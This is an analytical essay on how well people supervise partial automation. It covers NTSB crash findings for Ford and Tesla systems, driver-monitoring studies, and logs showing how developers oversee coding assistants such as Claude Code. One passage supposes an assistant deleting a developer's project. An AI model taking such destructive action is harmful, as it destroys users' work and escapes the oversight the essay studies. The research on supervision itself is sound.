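The Fords that crashed while using BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024 both had a camera aimed at the driver, which seems an obvious improvement on a steering sensor that a nudge of the wheel can satisfy. The NTSB recovered enough data from the vehicles to see how the cameras fell short.

The San Antonio driver had responded promptly to reminders earlier in the trip. Twice, as the car left hands-free mode, it prompted him to hold the wheel, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds. Then, 29 seconds before the crash, an alert with a chime prompted him to look at the road. Another followed at 8 seconds, when the stopped Honda was about 270 meters ahead. Each of these alerts meant that he had been looking away for at least five continuous seconds, and he apparently looked up each time.

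The driver then went back to glancing at the center screen for between 1 and 1.6 seconds at a time, and his brief looks up kept resetting the alert timer, so he got no further reminder. The camera took one still picture of him, two seconds before impact. His left eye looked closed and his right eye partly open, yet the system's confidence that he was attentive ranged from medium to high. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he insisted that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". If he believed that, his own judgment of his attention would be as unreliable as the system's estimate.

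The driver of a Chevrolet without cruise control, ahead of the Ford in the center lane, had just met the same hazard. She changed lanes to the right in time to avoid the Honda, but told investigators it was a narrow escape. She remembered no lights on the Honda, though police found its lights on after the crash. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per deciliter, about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment, and the NTSB thought that might be why he had stopped in the lane. Stopping there put him in great danger, though the Ford driver's attention alone might have saved him.

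In Philadelphia, eight days later at 3:16 a.m., the Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 and the driver of the Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Here too, another driver reached the stopped cars first. He or she swerved around them in a Hyundai, lost control and hit the barriers. The Prius and Elantra drivers were outside their cars or getting out when the Ford arrived at 72 mph. The NTSB thought that cannabis might have worsened the effect of the alcohol the Ford driver had drunk. It also found that the Ford's camera could not distinguish looking at a raised phone from looking at the road, so she could have used her phone without an alert. The camera was not designed to detect impairment either.

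The Ford was traveling at 72 mph in a work zone where the posted limit had been reduced from 55 mph to 45. BlueCruise can run with cruise control that reads speed limits, but drivers can leave that feature off or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. If the car was still using the old limit of 55, its speed would have been within that allowance. Nobody can check this, because none of the Ford's recorders stored the limit it had detected or whether the feature was on. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

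In both Ford crashes, the NTSB listed the driver's failure to respond first in the probable cause, as it had in Culver City. It named the inability of Ford's system to detect the stationary Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as one in Philadelphia. Both cars had continued in their lanes toward something the driver should have seen. In Mountain View, where the car steered into the barrier, the NTSB listed the car's steering first. Its findings have therefore not moved steadily from emphasizing the driver to emphasizing the design.

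The NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its monitoring add up short glances over a longer period, distinguish the road from a phone in the same line of sight, and time its alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short. It also wanted BlueCruise to require automatic emergency braking, which drivers could switch off while still using the hands-free mode. Ford's explanation to investigators addressed the braking but not the monitoring. Ford defended the way it weighed the risk of false alarms as "consistent with the industry". That may be right about the sensors, but it makes the driver's attention more important.

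### Katy and the danger of an early explanation

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). Within days, people were citing the crash as further evidence against Full Self-Driving. But on June 23, Tesla said the driver had overridden the system, according to Covering Katy.

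The recovered data supported Tesla. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on July 15, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

Police arrested the Tesla driver for manslaughter on July 1, and ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reported in mid-July that he had not entered a plea. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause. The data include the pedal's position but not his reason for pressing it. He might have pressed it deliberately, by mistake, or during a medical emergency. Whatever the reason, this does not look like the disengagement in the BlueCruise crashes, where the driver did nothing and the car kept going.

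A similar reversal had happened in Texas five years earlier. After a Model S crashed near Spring in April 2021, local officials said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and the story spread that the car had been driving itself. According to the NTSB's preliminary report (2021), investigators testing a similar car at the site could turn on cruise control but not automatic steering, and Autopilot needs both. The agency later concluded that the car had a driver, who was drunk and speeding.

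### What the reporting rules capture

Investigators rely on others to report crashes. Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. The window stops manufacturers from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. But a report that the system was "engaged" may describe a driver who had been in full control for up to 30 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile. The Katy crash meets the definition, even though the driver was pressing the accelerator to the floor.

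A manufacturer also has to know that a crash happened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month. Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but Ford's programs did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. In San Antonio, the car's BlueCruise recorder also saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Investigators therefore have no record of whether the forward sensors detected the Honda or whether a collision warning sounded.

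Tesla's cars send back more crash data than most other manufacturers' cars, but the data has gaps. A car may fail to report a crash that damages its antenna or happens where there is no cellular signal. NHTSA found that Tesla receives data largely for crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 set off an airbag. It also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes. Companies that collect more data therefore tend to report more crashes, and NHTSA did not use raw counts to rank the systems. In its Full Self-Driving inquiry, NHTSA said that limits in how Tesla labeled its data might also have led to under-reporting.

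The NTSB has been asking for better records since 2017. It asked the Transportation Department to define the data investigators need, and NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and miles driven with automation on. In 2026 it closed those requests, classifying the response as unacceptable, and replaced them with new ones. These would require Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of a reportable crash and to record the alerts they gave and whether each system was available or faulty.

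The public sees less than the agencies do because manufacturers can keep parts of their reports confidential. Journalists have tried to fill the gaps by matching the dates and places in federal records with local news. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two matches from October 2025, both made by Electrek. In both fatal crashes, another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used redacted filings to report three more from later that autumn. Such a match can show that a system was in use within the 30-second window, but given the Katy case, it would be rash to infer from this what the driver was doing.

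### Why crash files cannot give a rate

Even complete crash reports would leave out the trips on which a driver looked away for ten seconds and nothing happened, and those on which the driver caught an error in time. Researchers therefore can't tell from crash reports alone how common inattention is or how much it raises the risk.

Let *a* be the share of crashes in which the driver was inattentive, and *b* the share of all driving time with the system on in which drivers are inattentive. The crash rate during inattention, relative to the rate during attention, is

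a × (1 − b) / (b × (1 − a))

If we crudely count everyone who braked late in NHTSA's file as inattentive, then *a*, the share of crashes involving inattention, is 82%. Inattention then makes a crash nearly eleven times as likely if drivers are inattentive during 30% of ordinary driving, but only about 14% more likely if they are inattentive during 80% of it. The crash file is consistent with both possibilities because measuring *b*, the share of ordinary driving that is inattentive, requires a record of ordinary driving.

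Severity also affects which crashes are investigated. NHTSA sends special teams to some crashes. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reported nearly 50 such investigations of Teslas since 2016, with about two dozen deaths. Those crashes are far deadlier than average, partly because a death is a reason to investigate. A driver who dozes off in slow traffic and bumps the car in front may never appear in federal records. Investigators therefore see a larger share of the lapses that happen at high speed than of those at low speed.

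Tesla has the mileage data that investigators lack, and for years it has published figures in which its cars travel much farther between crashes with Autopilot than without it. But NHTSA notes that Tesla typically counts only crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. Counting crashes the same way with and without Autopilot would avoid one distortion. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes in the country would introduce it. If only 18% of those crashes involve an airbag, Teslas would look more than five times as safe even if there were no real difference.

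Where people use Autopilot also affects its crash rate. Suppose cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, and Autopilot has no effect. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, its users will crash about once every 3.1 million miles. If 30% of manual miles are on highways, drivers without it will crash about once every 1.3 million. Autopilot would appear more than twice as safe purely because of the roads it was used on. Drivers may also switch it off when rain starts or traffic gets complicated, so some of the hardest miles count as manual ones.

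These findings do not contradict Tesla's claim that its cars crash less with Autopilot on. NHTSA could find a defect by identifying crashes that better controls could foreseeably have prevented, without showing that Autopilot was worse than manual driving. A system can have such crashes and still prevent others. Tesla's rate measures the car and its driver together, so attentive drivers lower it when they take over before an airbag could go off. A car that seldom makes mistakes could have the same rate as one whose drivers catch nearly all of its mistakes, but only the first would stay safe if its driver stopped watching.

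## What cameras in ordinary drivers' cars recorded

Police reports can't supply *b*, the share of ordinary driving in which drivers are inattentive, and they are unreliable even for trips that end in a crash. In *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps on drivers' phones. The app data showed that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. Police had noted phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes.

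In a naturalistic study, volunteers drive a car fitted with cameras on their normal trips, usually for several weeks, with no assigned tasks. The cameras film the driver, the road ahead and the display that shows whether the automation is on. Coders then mark when each behavior starts and stops in the video, such as looking down, holding a phone or letting go of the wheel. For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023), Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues needed about a year and a half to code 297 hours of driving. They covered the automation's status on the monitor with strips of painter's tape, so that a coder who expected automation to distract people would not see distraction where there was none.

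Drivers behave very differently from one another. Among those in Cooper and colleagues' study who got any warnings from the car, some got one about every half hour and others nearly two a minute. Researchers therefore compare each driver's behavior with the automation on and off, or early and late in the trial. This accounts for differences between people but not between situations, because the driver decides when to switch the automation on.

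### Ten Volvo drivers and a correction

The best-known finding of this kind comes from a four-week trial that IIHS ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Ten of the 20 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. The other ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with only adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance but does not steer. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start.

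That figure is out of date. The researchers found errors in how they had coded the Volvo video and recoded all of it. They dropped the Range Rover data because it had not gone through the same checks. According to IIHS's correction, the ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show disengagement after a month, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

The revised paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, the Volvo drivers were about as disengaged as in manual driving, or less so. Automating the steering makes more difference than automating the speed, perhaps because a driver who still has to steer has to keep looking at the road. In the discarded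 Range Rover data, however, drivers were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with cruise control on than off, and increasingly so as they got used to it.

The large multiples also come from very small amounts of driving. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the same ten Volvo drivers, counting only highway driving above 25 mph. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time on Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. The odds rose about 9.6 times. In the reanalysis, the figure of 17 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 88) is a comparison with manual driving in the last two weeks, so IIHS's correction seems to have given the wrong baseline for it.

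The ten drivers together contributed about an hour of usable Pilot Assist driving in those last two weeks, so 6.2% of it is less than four minutes. The reanalysis also found roughly three times the odds of a broader set of distractions, including eating and grooming, but the interval of 0.96 to 11.2 just includes 1, which would mean no change.

### A group that was distracted from the start

Reagan and colleagues added two more groups in a 2024 paper, for 29 drivers in all. The groups drove the same two Volvos, and a dealer updated the cars' software between groups. Group A was the original ten drivers. Group B drove after an update that kept the automatic steering on in places where it used to turn off, such as some curves and tunnels. Group C drove after a second update, which gave the hands-on-wheel reminders more urgent colors and sounds.

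The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent on what the researchers call visual-manual tasks, such as handling a phone or the car's controls, eating and grooming. The last column gives each group's total Pilot Assist driving, on which those figures are based.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, first and second halves |
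|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Groups A and B look like a clear case of drift. At first the drivers did other tasks less with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it, but by the second half they did them more. Group A's drivers let go of the wheel and used their phones. Group B's drivers kept a hand on the wheel almost constantly and used electronics less than before, but the share of their Pilot Assist time spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1.1% to 24%.

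Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time on Pilot Assist from the beginning, and that share did not rise over time. It was twice as high as when they drove manually. Much of this distraction was probably just holding a phone, which took up 9% of the group's driving time across all modes. The drivers spent less than 1% of their time on Pilot Assist typing or scrolling.

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, drew on two earlier naturalistic studies to propose that drivers pass through phases. As Cooper and colleagues describe the model, drivers first learn what the system can do and don't fully trust it, and later become more willing to look away from the road. Cooper and colleagues point out that no single study had shown these phases. Group C seems to be evidence against the phases.

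Weeks may be the wrong unit for measuring how drivers' caution changes. Drivers in group C averaged two hours each on Pilot Assist in the first half of the trial, while those in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes each over the entire month. If caution wears off with hours of use, a driver in group C could have lost it in the first few days, and an average over two weeks would hide the change.

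Other causes are possible. The researchers recruited group C from people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week, and such drivers may have more attention to spare on a highway. The training also changed. Groups A and B heard mostly about Pilot Assist's limits and the conditions it was designed for, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it first. Pilot Assist's steering also dropped out less often for group C. With nine or ten people in each group, Reagan and colleagues could not separate these causes.

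The rise in groups A and B could come from careful drivers giving up Pilot Assist. Both groups used it less in the second half, and Reagan and colleagues think that some drivers tried it cautiously, decided against it and stopped. Losing those drivers would raise the average distraction in the remaining Pilot Assist driving even if nobody changed their habits. I expect this to matter most for group B, whose second-half figure comes from about 36 minutes of driving.

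There is good evidence that, by the second half of the study, every group was more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. The evidence that distraction increased gradually over a month is much weaker.

### How drivers learned the timing of Autopilot's reminders

Mueller and colleagues looked at what happened around each attention reminder, whereas the Volvo researchers sampled what drivers were doing. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Over a month, these drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

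The reminders began silently, with a small gray icon on the center screen, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond within about 15 seconds, the car usually added a tone, then two tones, then a continuous tone while it slowed down and locked the driver out. Drivers ended 98% of the reminders at the silent stage, mostly by nudging the wheel, 3% of the time with a knee or another part of the body. They could also flick a scroll wheel that normally adjusts the set speed.

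| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts in the whole group | 9 | 1 |

Silent reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalated ones became 64% less frequent. In the ten seconds before and after a silent reminder, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving.

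The 26% rise in reminders understates the change, because it combines reminders to drivers who had both hands off the wheel with reminders to drivers who were resting a hand on it without turning it. Multiplying the rates in the table by the share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel separates the two, though only approximately, because coders could not see the driver's hands in every clip. Reminders to drivers already touching the wheel fell from about 210 to about 140 per 1,000 miles, presumably because drivers learned to tug it occasionally. Reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to about 190.

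A driver who has learned the sequence of reminders can deal with them faster while being more distracted. Such a driver knows that a nudge of the wheel is enough at the silent stage, and that reaching the last stage means losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The easiest way to keep using a phone is to wait for the silent reminder, nudge the wheel, and go back to the phone. Each reminder is then shorter and hardly any escalate, but there are more of them. Based on the estimated rates and average lengths, drivers spent about 970 seconds per 1,000 miles under some kind of reminder in week 1 and about 1,040 in week 4, a slight increase even though each silent reminder took less time.

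Drivers who took both hands off the wheel after a reminder ended also did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. Mueller and colleagues describe drivers as learning to respond faster. The reminders did end sooner, but drivers took about 2.8 seconds to bring a hand back to the wheel in both weeks. Reminders may have ended sooner partly because drivers whose hands were already on the wheel had learned what would end them.

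The silent reminder, meant to return drivers' attention to the road, also drew their eyes to the screen. Drivers looked toward the road for 77% of the ten seconds before the reminder, 56% of the time while it was showing, and 74% afterward. Each drop lasted about three seconds and occurred a few hundred times per 1,000 miles.

Mueller and colleagues nevertheless see evidence, with some justification, that reminders and lockouts can shape behavior. Drivers had no hands on the wheel 48% of the time just before a silent reminder, 40% during it and 35% just after. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. Having both hands on the wheel made escalation less likely, as expected if the system responds to the behavior it is meant to discourage. They argue that people who can learn the limits of a lax system could also learn those of a stricter one.

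The evidence on lockouts is thin, however. One driver had 12 of the 16, and three others had the remaining four, so the decline mostly reflects one person's learning. That driver tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of the lockouts, once within two seconds. In eight of the nine lockouts where coders could see the driver's hands at the start, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, which suggests that some drivers didn't notice the reminder or didn't understand what they had to do. The study also had no group that drove without reminders, so we can't tell whether drivers would have let go of the wheel more without them.

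Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could start reminders earlier, escalate faster, and take into account how often a driver has set them off on the same trip, though they had not tested any of this. A count across the trip would address the pattern they found, because the twentieth nudge would have stronger consequences for the driver than the first. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blamed the way the system trains drivers, saying that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do just that.

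The same thing can happen with a camera. Pnina Gershon, an MIT researcher who worked on both the Volvo and the Tesla trials, calls glances or touches that satisfy the monitoring without fully restoring attention "check behaviors". She told the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics that a driver might look up just long enough to avoid an alert. The San Antonio driver's short glances kept Ford's timer from triggering one, whether or not he intended them to.

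### Days without automation

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a project by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and researchers at the University of Utah. Cooper and colleagues gave cars to 30 commuters who had never used Level 2 automation. Each commuter drove one of five models (two Teslas, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan) for six to eight weeks. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation on the interstate whenever they felt comfortable, and they did so more than 70% of the time.

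On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told each driver to leave the automation off. They compared that day with another from the same week with similar weather. This let them compare driving with the automation on to both the stretches when drivers chose to switch it off and the days when they had to leave it off.

Drivers texted more, did more non-driving tasks overall and looked more tired with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually. But the only clear difference from the days when they had to drive manually was that they listened to the radio more with the automation on.

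Cooper and colleagues' explanation is that people switch off the automation and put down their phones when driving gets harder, for example in heavy traffic or roadworks. Their data support the claim about automation, since drivers used it less when conditions were worse. If they are right, a study that compares automated driving with the remaining manual driving will make the automation look responsible for distraction that comes from easy roads.

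This is a serious problem for the Volvo trial's comparisons with manual driving, because the trial had no such control days. It doesn't easily explain why groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in their first two weeks. But Cooper and colleagues' findings could also explain the later rise. In their study, phone use went up week by week whether the automation was on or off. They suggest that people grew more comfortable multitasking in an unfamiliar car. Texting was also exceptionally low in the first week, perhaps because the drivers were still conscious of the cameras, and this low starting point alone could account for the increase in texting.

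Drivers who were getting used to the camera should become more distracted in manual driving too. Group A did, modestly. Group B became less distracted in manual driving while its distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, so getting used to the camera can't fully explain that increase, although group B's last two weeks include very little driving.

The Utah study had 30 drivers, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Some drivers used the automation on control days anyway, and the researchers had to discard 26 videos. The researchers also told drivers to use the automation often, so it was on during some driving that an owner might have done manually. Even so, the control day is the best feature of any of these studies, and surprisingly, others haven't copied it.

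The Utah and Tesla results agree on one point, which is that warnings from the cars became more frequent over the weeks, though in Utah this applies only to the drivers who got any. Cooper and colleagues read this as drivers testing the system's limits and settling into a more relaxed way of monitoring it, which they regard as functional. Mueller and colleagues saw drivers finding times to do other things. The same driver could fit both descriptions. The number of warnings can't settle which is closer, because it doesn't show whether the driver would have seen a stopped car.

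The project also tested the same people on set routes on two highways before and after those weeks. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers' response times to a signal suggested that partial automation at first took more mental effort than manual driving. After the weeks of practice, the effort with automation on had fallen, but only on the simpler highway. This fits the early caution of the Volvo drivers in groups A and B, and it suggests that drivers relax first where it seems safe to do so.

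### Takeovers that went well

In 2019, Lex Fridman's team at MIT published a larger and more optimistic study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. It argued that drivers kept up "functional vigilance", roughly meaning that they noticed and handled trouble when it mattered, whatever they did in between. The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. The team reviewed 18,928 instances of Autopilot being switched off and identified about 8,700 "tricky situations". According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The rest were classed as "other", and there were no slow responses or missed detections.

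Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the result, but The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the result fell well short of showing that worries about Autopilot were unfounded.

The main difficulty is that the team drew its sample from moments when Autopilot switched off, and in most of those the driver had just taken over. If a driver was reading a message while the car drifted toward the next lane and then corrected itself, Autopilot stayed on and the moment wasn't sampled. A late takeover could have appeared in the data, so finding none is some evidence that drivers who took over did so in time. But the study can't show what share of hazards drivers noticed, because the team didn't count the ones they missed.

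CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* reported that later MIT research had found Tesla owners relying on Autopilot to a dangerous degree, out of blind faith or because they misunderstood its limits. Both findings can be true, because drivers may look away more often and still nearly always be in time when they do take over, particularly if they choose quiet moments to look away.

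The newest dataset has the same gap as the 2019 study but shows takeovers in much finer detail. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Wang and Zhou excluded planned takeovers, such as those to turn or change lanes, and studied the 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off, so most of these takeovers were not responses to the system switching off.

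Drivers who acted first could still be in danger. A standard measure is time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With a 30-meter gap closing at 10 meters per second, it is three seconds. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover, because brakes take a moment to slow a car. A driver who looks up with two seconds left loses much of that time to this delay.

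The video in this dataset shows only the road, not where drivers were looking before they acted. Some of the recordings come from people who installed openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in their own cars and contributed drives made with it. These people may be more enthusiastic and knowledgeable than the average owner.

### Newer systems and the missing crashes

Manufacturers have since changed the systems used in these trials. The Volvos were from 2017 and the Utah cars from 2017 to 2019, and the Teslas in Mueller and colleagues' study didn't yet use their cabin cameras to monitor the driver. Nearly everyone drove a car designed for hands-on driving, and only one of the 30 people in Utah had the hands-free Cadillac. None of the trials tested Full Self-Driving, so they can't show whether drivers watch a car less closely when it also handles turns and traffic lights.

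LeBlanc studied Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, in customers' own cars, using events such as hard braking as a substitute for crashes. Drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control alone. This could be because the system helps cars avoid dangerous situations or because drivers switch it on in calm traffic.

The camera trials are also far too small to measure crashes. If drivers crash once per million miles, the 12,161 miles that Mueller and colleagues' drivers covered on Autopilot had about a one in eighty chance of including a crash. Evidence linking looking away to crashing therefore has to come from other research, most of it on manual driving. According to IIHS, looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. Automation may make looking away less dangerous by keeping the car in its lane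 and at a distance from the one in front, or more dangerous when the system itself makes a mistake.

Studies of whole fleets include crash data but don't show what drivers were doing. IIHS and its sister organization for insurance data found that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars gave no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. The automation's help and drivers' inattention may roughly cancel out, but the result would be the same if neither had much effect.

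The trials give a first idea of *b*. Group C's drivers were busy with something else for about a third of their time on Pilot Assist, and group A's for about 6% in their first two weeks. With 82% of drivers in NHTSA's Tesla crashes counted as inattentive, the formula makes a crash about nine times as likely during inattention if *b* is a third, and about 75 times as likely if it is about 6%. Neither result should be taken literally, because eating a sandwich in a Volvo is not the same as braking late in a Tesla, and a coder can't see that a driver staring at the road is thinking about work. The gap between the results also shows how much the estimate depends on which ten people happened to volunteer.

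The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes plans for a larger study using recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. That should be long enough for the novelty of the car and the camera to wear off. The researchers intend to look at crashes and near-crashes as well as distraction and drowsiness, and at whether drivers switch the automation on because they already plan to pick up the phone.

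## What coding-assistant logs, settings and incident reports show

Coding assistants produce far more data than the camera trials did. An Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people. But the logs can't show whether a developer was paying attention.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, in which the assistant never waits for permission, in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may come from people eventually changing a setting they had never wanted.

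More experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when the assistant starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

These figures could mean that people stop supervising as they get used to the product, but Anthropic favors the interpretation that they supervise differently. A new user who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, because she can object at the next prompt. An experienced user lets the assistant run, watches, and stops it when something goes wrong. If experienced users had simply stopped watching, they should have interrupted less, so the rise in interruptions is evidence against that explanation.

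The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that the people who stopped approving actions are now watching. Suppose the move to auto-approve explained the whole rise, each mode had a fixed interruption rate, and turns were split between the modes in the same proportions as sessions. For the average to go from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approve goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the rest. That gap seems too large, so something else probably changed as well. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Their turns may also be longer. If the chance of an interruption in any given minute stayed the same, turns 1.8 times as long would be enough to raise the rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody watched more closely.

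Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% applies equally to new and experienced users, which is a guess, corrective interruptions rose from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. In the remaining turns, a user who followed every step and found nothing wrong looks the same in the logs as one who wasn't watching.

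Interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the assistant's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better assistant needs less correcting, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that staff paid less attention.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's findings, because the study tracked the rate by calendar month rather than by each user's experience, but it gives no sign that developers as a whole were becoming more watchful.

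The developers made far more of their corrections after the assistant had finished. They pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting that it failed. They did so about as often in "vibe coding" sessions, where the assistant writes more than 99% of the code that the developer keeps. Those sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months. Evidently, people who write almost no code still look at the results, which is a form of supervision for any error they can undo.

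Users can only push back on problems they notice, and security weaknesses are easy to miss. Anyone who tries a login page will notice if it doesn't load, but not necessarily if it lets in attackers. Baumann and colleagues used an automated scanner to look for security weaknesses and found 0.47 new ones per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded work, compared with 0.12 in code that people had written entirely themselves. The gap may partly reflect different kinds of projects.

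The habit of reading code also does not carry over to reading commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the assistant's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The SWE-chat sample probably leaves out some of the worst sessions. *AgentLogs* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, points out that developers had to install a logging tool and commit its records along with their code, which favors sessions that went well. If an assistant deleted a project, the developer would have little to commit, so the session might not enter the sample.

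### How long the assistant works alone

According to Anthropic, the median length of a turn stayed near 45 seconds from late 2025 into early 2026. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled, or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust contributed as well as the models' growing ability. Baumann and colleagues found a similar spread, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

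Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from its own company, which sells analytics on software teams. It classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length.

Much of that difference follows from how Jellyfish defined its terms. It measured supervision as the share of time in which the person was active, and it counted a turn as ending when the person next typed something. A minute of typing followed by a minute of work by the assistant counts as 50% supervision, but a minute of typing followed by an hour of work counts as under 2%. A developer who silently watches the screen for the whole hour scores almost as low as one who has left.

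Long turns also contain less activity than their length suggests. One run in the Jellyfish data lasted over three hours because the assistant was waiting for an automated build to finish, which is not comparable to three hours of driving with nobody watching the road. Another run only checked something every ten minutes.

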